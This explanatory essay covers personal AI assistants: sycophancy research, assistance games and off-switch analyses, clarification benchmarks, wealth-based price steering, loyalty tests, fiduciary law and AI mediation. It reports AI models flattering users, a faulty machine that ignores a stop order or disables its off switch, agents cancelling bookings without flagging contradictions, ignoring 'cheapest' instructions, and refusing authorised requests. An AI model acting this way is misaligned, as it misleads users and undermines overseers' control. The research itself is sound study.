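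The researchers trained a small model with an AI judge in place of human raters. The judge followed written criteria for values such as supportiveness, and some of these criteria directly rewarded agreement. The criteria for "social harmony" favoured avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was wrong about the facts. Emphasising such values produced 2.95 points more inappropriate agreement than suppressing them. The researchers had picked the 20 values because they seemed likely to have this effect, and among values picked at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. Still, a developer who removed every human rating could reintroduce sycophancy through a well-meant instruction.

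The three papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Together, they suggest that preference training is one of several causes of sycophancy, and probably not the main one in small open models. They don't establish whether the same is true of the assistants most people use, because outsiders can't inspect those models at each stage of training, and OpenAI's own account of GPT-4o partly blamed user ratings.

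The largest effect Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured did not require any training. When they placed a one-paragraph profile of the user before a question, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, by 7 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The profiles were synthetic and the questions were written to invite agreement, so the rates in daily use may be quite different. But assistants such as dots and Muse depend on stored details to work out what a user wants, and the same details can make a model more likely to tell that user what they would like to hear.

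## Assistants that treat the user's goal as uncertain

Training on approval gives an assistant a score to maximise, and developers decide how that score works before the user starts using the assistant. Researchers mainly at the University of California, Berkeley, have proposed an assistant with no fixed goal, which would learn what its user wants as it works. The computer scientist Stuart Russell summarised the idea in three principles, which Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) restate in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. The machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

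### A reward that only the user knows

The formal version is now usually called an assistance game. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described a person and a machine that act in the same world and receive the same reward,

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

where s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the person's and the machine's actions, and θ describes what the person wants. The person knows θ. The machine has only a probability for each possible θ, which it updates as it watches what the person does. For the traveller, θ might include how many dollars an hour of layover is worth.

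An assistance game differs from inferring a person's reward and adopting it. A machine that adopted the reward of someone making their morning coffee would try to get coffee for itself, whereas a machine in an assistance game tries to get the person their coffee.

Because the person and the machine share a reward, the person has a reason to teach and the machine has a reason to learn. In one example, a person can make two items of office supplies, after which a robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. If the person values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51, they would make two staples when working alone. A robot that saw this would probably infer a clear preference for staples and make 90, worth 45.9 to the person. If the person instead makes one of each, they lose 0.02, but a robot that reads this as near-indifference will make 50 of each, worth 50. Nobody has to program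 this teaching separately. However, the person and the robot must understand each other's signals, and the best joint strategy assumes that they could coordinate perfectly beforehand.

### Why an uncertain assistant would ask

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a smaller game to study when a machine would let a person stop it. The machine can act at once, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person can approve the action or stop the machine. The action is worth u to the person, and stopping is worth 0.

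Suppose the traveller has a ticket with a long layover, and a seat opens on a direct flight that leaves at 6 a.m. The traveller knows whether rebooking would help, but the assistant has to estimate. It estimates a 70% chance that rebooking would leave the traveller 60 points better off, and a 30% chance that the early start would ruin the day before and leave them 100 points worse off.

- Rebooking at once is worth E[u] = 0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 100 = 12.
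- Asking first is worth E[max(u, 0)] = 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 0 = 42.

Asking is never worth less than acting, because max(u, 0) is at least as large as u for every value of u, so its average is at least as large too. That average also can't fall below 0, so asking is never worse than doing nothing. The gap of 30 is the expected loss that the traveller prevents by saying no. It disappears only if the assistant is certain what the traveller will answer.

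This result is attractive because the assistant needs no separate rule about respecting a veto. It has a reason to seek the traveller's answer, since the answer is evidence about the goal it is pursuing.

But the traveller may answer wrongly, perhaps because they forgot about a dinner the night before. If they misjudge either case with probability q, asking is worth

42(1 − q) − 30q = 42 − 72q

which falls to 12, the value of acting at once, when q is about 0.42. So the traveller could be wrong two times in five and asking would still be slightly better.

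People probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this with the noisily rational formula. With one fairly forgiving setting (β = 50), the traveller would turn down the good flight 23% of the time and accept the bad one 12% of the time. Asking would then be worth about 29.

As the assistant grows more confident, asking is worthwhile only if the user makes fewer mistakes. If it were 95% sure that the traveller would gain, acting would be worth 52 and asking 57, and asking would lose its advantage if the traveller answered wrongly just 8% of the time. Sometimes the assistant is right not to defer, as when a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool doesn't let the toddler switch it off.

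In December 2025, Benavoli and colleagues reworked the analysis so that the assistant first learns from the user's choices between pairs of options, then decides whether to act, do nothing or defer.

| | Assistant certain what the user wants | Assistant uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| User always chooses correctly | Deferring ties with the best alternative | Deferring is always best |
| User sometimes makes mistakes | Deferring is never best | Deferring is best if the user's knowledge outweighs their mistakes |

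An assistant that is certain of the user's preferences doesn't defer to the user, even when its certainty is misplaced. In 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy choices to learn from, an assistant that kept only its single best estimate of those preferences never deferred. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't use models that give only point predictions.

Making an assistant as unsure as possible doesn't solve the problem either. An assistant that learns little from what the traveller has already told it will keep proposing poor flights, and the loss grows with the number of flights it could propose.

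### When the assistant's model of the user is wrong

The calculation assumes that the assistant's 70% and 30% are correct. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which they can be wrong. One machine in ten has a reward function with a flipped sign, and for half of all users this makes a harmful action look excellent to the machine. The user loses 50 in those 5% of cases and gains at most 2 in any other, so they lose on average however cleverly they give orders.

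A stop button doesn't help, because the faulty machine calculates that carrying on is better than stopping for every possible user, so an order to stop can't change its decision. Programming the machine to obey the button regardless restores a positive expected value (0.9), unless the machine can find a route that avoids the button. Carey argued that safety should depend on getting one small, checked component right rather than on an error-free model of everything a user might care about.

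An assistant's model of what its user wants can also go wrong by leaving something out. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves that when a person sometimes gives bad orders, a robot that works out what they want can do better than one that follows every order. Such a robot obeys less as it learns. But if its model omits something the person cares about, it obeys less than it should, and the person may be better off with a robot that always obeys. An assistant that knows only about fares and flight times might overrule a traveller who wants the slower route because it stops in their sister's city.

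Their remedy is to err towards obedience. A robot whose model includes too many considerations is more obedient, and it still does better than a blindly obedient one. Under one common method of estimation, a robot should nearly always follow a person's first order, so if it calculates that it should refuse that order, its model is probably missing something.

Benavoli and colleagues propose a firmer safeguard, in which an instruction to shut down takes priority over any gain on the task. Products that require approval for every purchase apply a similar rule. Such rules protect the traveller from an assistant that is confident but mistaken, which uncertainty alone doesn't do. But if an assistant stops because a rule requires it, that isn't evidence that it is uncertain about what the traveller wants.

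An assistant that is uncertain about its user's goal may also learn it from sources other than the user. In the off-switch game, the machine can learn only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned that a machine with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself. An assistant with access to the traveller's inbox has many such sources. Looking up the dinner in the calendar is often better than asking about it, but the more the assistant can look up, the less reason it has to leave the decision to the traveller.

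### What a question costs, and who can answer it

The traveller also has to read and answer each question. In the flight example, asking is worthwhile only if the penalty for that effort is less than 30 points, or less than 5 if the assistant is 95% confident. Benavoli and colleagues found that with any penalty, an assistant that is certain never asks, even if the user never makes mistakes. They advise people who want to keep control not to penalise questions, which is sensible but hard to follow when the assistant asks many in a day.

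It is better for an assistant to ask fewer, more useful questions. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), an agent asks only when it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the user's goal and improve what it does next, which is close to what the theory recommends. Users also differ in how they like to be asked. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) describes an assistant that correctly chose to ask for each missing fact in a separate turn, but then declared that nothing was missing and made a calendar booking.

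Asking the user helps only if they can judge the proposal, and the assistant often knows more about it than they do. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot whose sensors show that a shelf bracket is about to fail. The supervisor, who can't see this, thinks there is a 30% chance of a hidden hazard. Retrieving an item at high speed has a payoff of −840 if there is a hazard and 430 if there isn't, so she expects +49 on average and would approve. Asking her carries a penalty of 100 and would only lead to her approval, so the robot goes ahead despite what it has detected.

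If she and the robot both understood that it asks only when it has found a hazard, its question would warn her and she would stop it. If an assistant asks for approval at every step, its requests no longer warn the user of a hazard. Unlike the robot in the model, a language model can explain what it found, so it could tell the traveller that the new connection leaves only 35 minutes to change terminals.

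When an assistant can't tell the user everything it knows, its best policy may be to act sometimes without asking, even if the user is perfectly rational. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* by Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), the user knows which version of an operating system is running, and the assistant knows which version its file-deletion code suits but can't tell the user. One kind of mismatch can crash the computer, while the other does little harm. If the assistant always asks before running the code, the average result is worth 1. If it runs the less dangerous code without asking and asks only about the other, the average is 1.75. Garber and colleagues also proved that if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, always deferring to the user is among the best policies. But if communication improves only partly, the best policy may be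 to defer less than before.

### When the user doesn't know either

In an assistance game, the person already knows θ at the start and θ stays fixed, but people often work out what they want only while choosing. *Beyond expert users* (2026) tested five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with simulated shoppers who formed their preferences during the conversation. The models did well when they received the full preferences at the start, but none did as well by talking to the shopper. They also fell short in an easier version where the right questions could have recovered every preference, so some of the failure came from poor questioning rather than the shoppers' indecision.

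*AcCoRD* (2026), a test that covers shopping and travel planning, found that models struggle most with preferences that no available option can satisfy and preferences that emerge only partway through. For example, a traveller may discover how much they dislike early departures only after seeing that every direct flight leaves at dawn.

A user may be unable to rank some options, such as a cheap trip and a restful one. Benavoli and colleagues proved that a person forced to choose between such options will look error-prone, because they may choose differently on different days. The table implies that an assistant that attributes this to mistakes has less reason to defer to the user, even though these decisions are the most personal. Benavoli and colleagues suggest letting people answer that they can't choose, and having the assistant learn several competing values instead of a single ranking.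 This stops the assistant from inventing a preference, but someone still has to pick a flight, and helping the traveller decide may influence what they come to want.

### How closely today's assistants fit the theory

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only in tiny worlds with about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) scaled the approach up to the building game Minecraft, where an assistant helped people build houses without seeing the plans and there were more than 10^400 possible goals. A standard reinforcement learning method mostly learned to do nothing, because early guesses about an unknown house tended to be wrong and lost points. The successful system first estimated the probability of each type of block at each location, then planned using those estimates.

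When a person broke one block of a wall that was too tall, the assistant inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks. People rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. A house plan is a much clearer goal than most people bring to an assistant, though. Laidlaw and colleagues only sketched how to train a language model this way, with one model playing a user who has a hidden task and another judging whether the assistant completed it.

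Ordinary preference training discourages models from asking questions, because it rewards single replies that people rate highly, and a question leaves the task unfinished. When a request leaves something out, a model may fill the gap according to its own tendencies. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) gave 28 models identical hotel-booking tasks, and the average price per night ranged from $247 to $393 depending on the model.

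Developers can train models to ask users what they want. In *ADAPT*, Patel, Puig and colleagues (2025) had models make breakfast for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, and found that the models asked too few questions. They then trained a model using a teacher model that was given the preferences, and added a question to the training data only if it made the teacher's next action easier to predict. The trained model beat the best untrained approach by 6.1% at satisfying new users' preferences. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that with prompting alone, models either asked about everything or asked vague questions, so they used separate rewards for the decision to ask and the usefulness of the reply.

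The most informative recent test is *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which penalizes agents both for asking too little and for asking too much. It contains 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail. In one version the agent should act, and in the other it should refuse or ask, for instance because the instruction is ambiguous. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts or always asks scores zero, and one that decides at random whether to act scores at most 25%.

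| | Best score among 17 models | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Missing detail in the instruction | 69.4% | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Ambiguous instruction | 53.3% | GLM-5 |
| All eight kinds of problem | 59.5% | Gemini 3.1 Pro |

The models completed 80.6% of the tasks they should have done, but correctly held back on only 59.1% of the others. Seven of them cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. The newest models tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and current ones may well do better. But *iPrefBench* (October 2026) tested seven frontier agents on underspecified phone tasks and still found that they struggled most to recognise which information they could get only by asking the user.

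Better scores wouldn't show that a model works like the assistant in the theory. The theorem is about a system that maximises the user's reward under a sound estimate of what the user wants. A language model's questions might come from such an estimate or from training that rewarded questions in similar situations, and its behaviour on familiar tasks could look identical in either case.

One way to tell them apart is to check whether the model asks more often when a mistake would do more harm. In the flight example, doubling the possible loss to 200 would make acting at once worth −18 and leave asking worth 42. The models that Liu and colleagues tested showed little sign of adjusting in this way. They held back correctly in 58.5% of the tasks that required changing something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and in 61.8% of those that required only a report. The comparison is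 rough because a mistaken report can also do harm, but an assistant that weighed the traveller's possible losses should usually be more careful about cancelling a ticket than about describing one.

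## Whose interests the assistant serves

After a year of reading a traveller's email, an assistant may know that the traveller would pay up to $90 more to avoid a long layover. It could use this to rule out routes the traveller would hate. It could also pick a direct flight that costs $85 more than the cheapest direct one, because the airline pays a commission and the traveller probably won't object. Both uses rely on the same knowledge, but only the first is loyal. Loyalty means serving the user's interests when they conflict with someone else's, so an assistant can understand its user very well and still be disloyal.

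At least four parties usually have a stake in a purchase. The user wants a good ticket, and the merchant wants to sell one at a good price. The developer trains the model, and the deployer turns it into a product. OpenAI both develops and deploys dots, and Meta does the same with Muse, but a travel company could build an assistant on another company's model. Who pays for the assistant largely determines which of these interests compete with the user's.

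### Commissions, subscriptions and advertising

On Meta's earnings call on 21 October, Mark Zuckerberg said the company plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). He expects Muse to bring in more revenue per user than Meta's apps do (Bell, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*). Meta's launch announcement had mentioned subscriptions but no fee on sales.

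The size of this conflict depends on how Meta calculates the fee. If it took 5% of the price, a $500 ticket would earn it $5 more than a $400 ticket and cost the traveller $100 more. A flat fee per sale would remove the reason to favour the expensive ticket, but Meta would still earn nothing from merchants who don't pay the fee, or when the best advice is to buy nothing. The fee gives Meta a motive to steer users, but that isn't evidence that Muse does so. Meta also has a reason not to steer them, since users who found out might leave.

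At launch, only paying ChatGPT users could have a Dot, though Altman told reporters to expect a mass-market product "for billions of people someday", according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day*. A company funded by subscriptions earns the same whichever ticket the traveller buys. It still has a reason to please the traveller, so that they renew, and a reason to limit the search for fares, because computing power costs money. These conflicts seem milder than the one a commission would create, but Altman's remark leaves open who would pay for an agent with billions of users.

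Meta says that its AI agent, Muse, contains no advertising and that the company doesn't share users' conversations with its advertising systems, according to The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*. Amazon's assistant has closer ties to its advertisers. Alexa for Shopping, launched in May 2026, recommends products using a customer's shopping history. In *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) point out that Amazon doesn't tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against others, or whether advertising relationships affect its recommendations. They describe an incentive but don't show that Amazon acts on it.

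An assistant without advertisements can still raise the same problem if merchants pay for the sales it generates. A recommendation influenced by such a fee would look like ordinary advice, without the label that an advertisement can carry.

### Higher prices for wealthier users

Assistants can also recommend more expensive options when nobody pays them to. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) reports 325,000 experiments on agents built from 13 models. The experiments involved no commissions and no instruction to consider anyone's wealth.

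Priyanshu and colleagues invented 32 users, all named Alex, who differed in their finances, job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Each of these five attributes had two possible values, and the 32 users covered every combination, so the wealthy and struggling users were otherwise alike on average. Each user asked for a flight from Denver to Chicago, a health insurance plan, or doctoral programmes in computer science. The agent searched a fixed list of 200 options and recommended five. The researchers then compared the average price of the five recommendations for wealthy and struggling users who had made the same requests.

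In the main condition, the agent could look up Alex's profile. In other conditions, it had only an inbox of ten emails. One email, with the subject "Your Annual Tax Filing", mentioned $847,000 in capital gains if Alex was wealthy and $31,400 in wages if not.

Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthy users in every domain where they gave usable results. Some Gemini models invented options so often that the researchers left out part of their results. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest effect overall, with gaps of $198 for flights and $284 a month for insurance, compared with $92 and $122 for GPT-5.5.

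Recommended prices rose more for wealthy users than they fell for struggling ones. Agents recommended flights to wealthy users that cost $85 more than those recommended by an agent that knew nothing about its user, while the flights they recommended to struggling users cost $51 less. For insurance, the differences were $172 more for wealthy users and $14 less for struggling ones.

Hiding the user's finances nearly closed the gap. Hiding only their job, health, life events or neighbourhood mostly left it in place and sometimes widened it. GPT-5.5's insurance gap, for instance, rose from $122 to $171 when the user's job was hidden. When agents could read the user's whole inbox instead of a profile, the flight gap was about a third as large on average, but limiting them to fewer emails could widen it. Claude Opus 4.8's gap was $59 when it could read all ten emails and $248 when it could read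 only two. This is probably because agents open the financial emails first, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did in 97% of its two-email trials, and then have little information about the user except their wealth.

An agent can also have information about a user's wealth and make little use of it. GPT-5-nano looked up the user's finances in 87% of trials, but its flight gap was only $13.

### A guess about taste, or disobedience

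These gaps don't yet show that an agent worked against anyone. A person with $847,000 in capital gains may well prefer a direct flight and a better seat, so when Alex asks only for "a flight", recommending a comfortable one could be a reasonable guess, as Priyanshu and colleagues accept. The guess is much harder to defend when Alex asks for the cheapest flight, because Alex has said that price matters most.

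| Model | Flight gap across all requests | Flight gap when asked for the cheapest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $20 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $208 |

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5 mostly stopped relying on the guess once the user gave an instruction, which fits the innocent explanation fairly well. But when asked for the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash still recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to financially struggling ones.

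The $208 that Priyanshu and colleagues report is the difference between the two groups' averages. They misread it when they write that users who wanted the cheapest option received one costing $208 more. The cheapest flight on the list cost $91, and even a perfectly obedient agent would average more than $91 over five recommendations.

The average also doesn't show the order of the list. A $91 ticket followed by four comfortable alternatives at about $397 each would average $336, and few travellers would call that disobedient. But Priyanshu and colleagues report that the models mostly offered the more expensive itinerary without mentioning a cheaper one. An agent that followed the instruction would also have had no reason to give the two groups different lists. Disobedience therefore better explains Gemini 2.5 Flash's results, though the price of its top recommendation would have been a clearer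 test.

Asking for a flight under $200 worked better than asking for the "cheapest" one. It nearly closed the price gap for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The limit itself explains part of this, since flights priced between $91 and $200 can't differ by more than $109.

The study's users were invented, each made a single request, and the 13 models tested didn't include the ones behind Muse and dots. Nobody profited from the expensive tickets, so the study doesn't show agents serving a rival interest. Priyanshu and colleagues call the pattern "adversarial delegation", which sounds more hostile than the behavior they found. But a company that earned a percentage of each sale would lose money by correcting even an accidental bias toward expensive tickets, so the bias could persist.

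### Two tests of loyalty

Researchers have also tested loyalty directly, using different ideas of what it is. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, treat it as control over information when an agent deals with outsiders. For example, if an agent is negotiating a tenant's rent and the landlord asks how flexible the tenant is, a frank, helpful answer would cost the tenant money. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), which describes a similar test, attributes such failures to the same training that produces sycophancy. On that account, the agent tries to please whoever it is talking to, in this case the landlord.

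The test that Huang and colleagues built, LoyalAgent-Bench, has 10,298 samples. In some, a second model plays the other party. It knows none of the user's secrets at the start, and it tries to work them out from the agent's reply. The leakage score is

L = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where sᵢ is how fully the other party could recover secret i, from 0 to 1, and wᵢ is how much that secret matters, from 1 to 3. Say the tenant's secrets are their maximum rent (weight 3), their moving deadline (2) and their love of the kitchen (1). A reply that gives away the maximum and hints at the deadline, with s = 0.33, scores (3 + 0.66)/6, or 0.61. A separate score measures progress on the task, so an agent can't do well on both by refusing to talk.

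The remaining samples test whether outsiders can manipulate the agent. The agent reads material that includes tricks such as fabricated endorsements or false urgency, then chooses between options. It succeeds if it picks the one that the genuine evidence supports.

| Model | Private information leaked | Correct choices despite manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11% | 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19% | 84% |
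| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B after loyalty training | 6% | 71% |

The loyalty training used reinforcement learning, with rewards based on what a simulated opponent could infer and on whether the agent resisted manipulation. Prompting alone reduced GPT-5.5's leakage to 16% but slightly raised Claude's. Training another small model on mathematics made it much better at mathematics but no more loyal overall, which suggests that improving general ability doesn't automatically improve loyalty.

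An agent could also learn to protect secrets by lying about them. Huang and colleagues checked 500 replies from each model before and after training. They found false or misleading statements in at most 3.1% of replies, with similar rates both times.

*Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026), a report for Stanford's Loyal Agents Initiative, defines loyalty as keeping specific promises in a contract. For example, the contract forbids letting a seller's payment influence a recommendation without disclosure. A separate file lists the user's spending limits and approved sellers. GPT-4o mini worked under this contract in the April 2026 run, and a judge model passed it in 33 of 40 consumer scenarios and all 7 business scenarios.

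The check on sellers' payments applied to only three of the 47 scenarios. The agent passed all three, but three cases are far too few to show that it would resist commissions in general. The failure Greenwood discusses most is excessive caution, in which the agent declined requests the user had authorised. GPT-4o mini was also a small, old model by April 2026, and Greenwood warns against treating the pass rates as broad evidence.

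An agent could do well on one test and badly on the other. If it kept the tenant's maximum rent secret but also secretly took money from a letting agency, Huang and colleagues' test might well miss the payments, because the opponent is always an outsider and never the company behind the agent. An agent that disclosed every payment but told the landlord the tenant's limit would pass Greenwood's check on sellers' payments. Gemini 2.5 Flash's expensive flights involved neither an outsider nor a payment. Greenwood's contract could cover them under its duty of obedience, but only if a scenario tested for it.

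### Who would owe the user loyalty

Greenwood turned to contracts partly because AI companies don't promise loyalty. In April 2026, Greenwood surveyed the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok and found none that accepted a duty of loyalty, although *AI loyalty* (2020) had predicted that loyalty would be a significant marketing advantage for an assistant. All four left the user with much of the risk of relying on the product.

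The law requires some people who act for others, such as trustees and lawyers, to put the other person's interests ahead of their own. It calls them fiduciaries. Genasci Smith and colleagues want the companies that develop and deploy AI agents to be fiduciaries too, starting in healthcare and finance. They argue that the duty can't fall on the software because software isn't a legal person and has no money to pay damages. They also doubt that courts would extend the existing law of agency to these companies, so they ask Congress for a statute that would cover only the tasks a user delegates.

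In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner proposed the AI AGENT Act, which would forbid agents from benefiting their provider to the user's detriment. It was still a discussion draft when Genasci Smith and colleagues wrote in August.

*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) makes a moral argument for a similar duty. Someone becomes a fiduciary by undertaking to act for another person, who reasonably relies on them. Lange argues that companies do this when they design an assistant that presents itself as being on the user's side, regardless of the terms of service. The duty falls on whoever controls the relevant decisions, so a developer and a deployer may share it. It would cover an assistant that someone has used for months and trusted with personal details, but the case for it is weaker with a tool used for a single session.

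Lange sets out four duties:

- **Loyalty** forbids a company to put its own interests ahead of the user's. Acting under a conflict of interest is a breach even if nobody is harmed, just as a trustee does wrong by investing the trust's money in a venture she profits from, even if it succeeds. The company has to remove the conflict, keep it from influencing decisions, or stop the activity. It might separate the staff who set training goals from those responsible for revenue.
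- **Care** requires a company to look for harm that users can't see. The wealth gap is a good example, because a traveller sees one list of flights while the developer could compare thousands. A developer that could look and doesn't is in breach.
- **Candour** requires a company to tell users what they need to know to protect themselves, including important changes to the assistant. Telling them at sign-up that the assistant tends to flatter isn't enough, because people forget or assume that this particular compliment is sincere.
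- **Good faith** limits a company's reasons for changing an assistant that people already rely on. Lange imagines a developer that makes its assistant push back more often because it thinks this is better for users. It announces the change and expects to lose engagement. Lange still counts this as a breach, because users never signed up for the developer's view of what is good for them.

The verdict on good faith is debatable. Lange also says that flattery breaches candour, so a developer whose assistant flatters people seems obliged to make it push back more. Lange allows such changes but asks for a documented justification and, where possible, a setting that lets users choose, though users who could switch the flattery back on might well do so.

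Genasci Smith and colleagues list more specific obligations. Companies would have to disclose referral fees and similar arrangements, and could not steer users towards their own or their partners' products in ways that materially undermine the users' interests. They would need consent to use an agent's data for anything beyond the user's instructions, such as advertising or training. They would also need consent before certain high-stakes actions.

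### Whether companies could keep the duty

Companies already owe duties to their shareholders, who would presumably like the commissions. Genasci Smith and colleagues answer that healthcare and financial firms manage duties to both shareholders and patients or clients, and that the duty to a patient or client sometimes comes first. Lange adds that a loyal company can make a profit, as long as it doesn't put users' interests second to get it. This is a decent answer for commissions, because a company could charge users directly or keep information about fees away from the system that ranks the flights.

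Lange's account works less well for engagement. Lange says that a financial adviser's commission is at least separate from the advice, but that a company may have trained its assistant on the signals that measure engagement. If nobody can separate the assistant's advice from the influence of engagement, the account requires the company to stop, which would be drastic for products that many people find useful.

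Disclosing conflicts of interest would be simpler than banning them, but disclosure helps only people who have the time and skill to evaluate it and another service they could use. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that an agent's user may never see the options it passed over. The traveller could read that "we may receive a fee" and still not know whether the fee had changed this recommendation.

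Companies may also object that they can't guarantee the good faith of a system whose workings they don't fully understand. The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* replies that this would be a case against deploying such agents, not against regulating them. But that reasoning would rule out many useful assistants along with the disloyal ones. Lange's version of loyalty is less demanding because it applies to how the company makes decisions, such as what to reward in training and why, and a company can keep records of those decisions.

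Even a company willing to serve its users' interests would have to know what those interests are. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) interprets loyalty as serving people's best interests, since their instructions will always be incomplete. That again creates a risk of paternalism. The paper discusses pairing a general duty of loyalty with firmer rules for particular settings. For instance, a rule against undisclosed commissions can be applied without knowing how much the traveller values a direct flight.

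Enforcement may be the hardest part. A traveller who pays $60 too much for a partner hotel probably won't find out, and is unlikely to sue if they do. Genasci Smith and colleagues accept that private lawsuits wouldn't be enough, and want companies to report unauthorised actions, financial damage and major departures from instructions to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency. But someone has to notice an incident before it can be reported, and people can rarely detect one from a single booking.

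## What a group wants: AI mediators and delegates in collective deliberation

A traveller's assistant can serve one person, but researchers are also building tools for groups, such as the residents of a town, and a group may not want any single thing. An AI mediator turns many people's views into statements meant to express common ground. An AI delegate speaks or votes for one person in a group process. Even a mediator that understood every member perfectly would need a rule for combining their views, and no one could work out which rule to use just by learning more about the members.

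Suppose a town asks 100 residents whether to close its high street to cars. Sixty want it closed every day and 25 want it closed only at weekends. The other 15, mostly shopkeepers and people who can't walk far, want it kept open. On a scale from 0 (terrible) to 6 (exactly my view), each group would rate four candidate statements as follows.

| Statement | The 60 | The 25 | The 15 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
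| Close the street to cars every day | 6 | 2 | 0 | 4.10 |
| Close it at weekends | 3 | 6 | 1 | 3.45 |
| Keep it open to cars | 0 | 1 | 6 | 1.15 |
| Make the street safer and more pleasant | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.00 |

If the town goes by average approval, it publishes the statement for daily closure, which has the highest mean rating. That pleases the 60, but 15 people rate it at zero. Common ground, in its strictest sense, is the statement whose least satisfied reader is as satisfied as possible. Here that is the statement for a safer and more pleasant street, which nobody rates below 3. It is also the least useful to the council, because it doesn't mention cars.

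Proportional representation needs more than one statement. If the town publishes four, each should represent a quarter of its 100 residents, so the quota is 25 people. The group of 60 fills two quotas with ten people left over, and the group of 25 fills exactly one. The group of 15 falls short, so its members aren't entitled to a statement. They would be if the town published seven, because the quota would drop to just over 14. Whoever sets the number of statements therefore also decides which groups are entitled to one.

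All these results follow from the same ratings. A shopkeeper who complains that the AI ignored them may have found an error in how it read their opinion, or may be objecting to the rule.

### How the Habermas Machine writes a statement

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which a team led by Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2024. The team named it after Jürgen Habermas, a theorist of how communication leads to mutual understanding. Several of its makers explain how it works in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026). A small group receives a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and the members never talk to each other directly.

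1. Each member writes a short opinion with reasons.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements, for example 32.
3. Another model predicts, from each member's written opinion, how that member would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects the leading drafts.
5. The members rank those drafts themselves, and the winner becomes the group's statement.
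6. The members write critiques of it, and the system uses them to produce revised statements in the same way. The members then choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The process takes about 15 minutes per question. Its middle steps amount to a simulated election. When the researchers tested the system with parts removed, they found that the election contributed most to how strongly people endorsed the result.

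The voting rule, the Schulze method, uses rankings and ignores how strongly people feel. Tessler and colleagues give a good reason for this: ratings reward exaggeration. On the high street, the 15 slightly prefer weekend closure to daily closure. If they pretended to love weekend closure by rating it 6 instead of 1, its average would rise to 4.20, just above the 4.10 for daily closure. In a ranked vote, daily closure would still beat weekend closure by 60 to 40.

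But the Schulze method doesn't select for common ground either. A statement that beats every other one head to head always wins, and daily closure beats each of its rivals with at least 60 votes. The rule would help the other 40 only if the drafting model wrote something that many of the 60 preferred to a plain statement of their own position, perhaps daily closure with exemptions for deliveries and disabled drivers. People often like a statement better when it sounds fair, so this may be how the system works in practice. In an earlier version, the researchers could choose between rules, from one that weighted everyone's ratings equally to one that counted only the most dissatisfied member's rating.

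The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. The researchers recruited 439 people for the comparison with human mediators, according to Huxley's *Habermas's Machine*. People preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and found it more logical and informative, according to Positive News' *AI mediation tool could help people find common ground*. The machine wrote its statement in seconds, while the human mediators took minutes.

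A 56% preference is a modest lead, and the human mediators weren't professionals. Data Phoenix's *DeepMind researchers trained an AI to see if it could mediate discussions* explains that the researchers picked one member of each six-person group at random to mediate. So the system writes somewhat better group statements than an ordinary participant, but a trained facilitator might still do better than the system.

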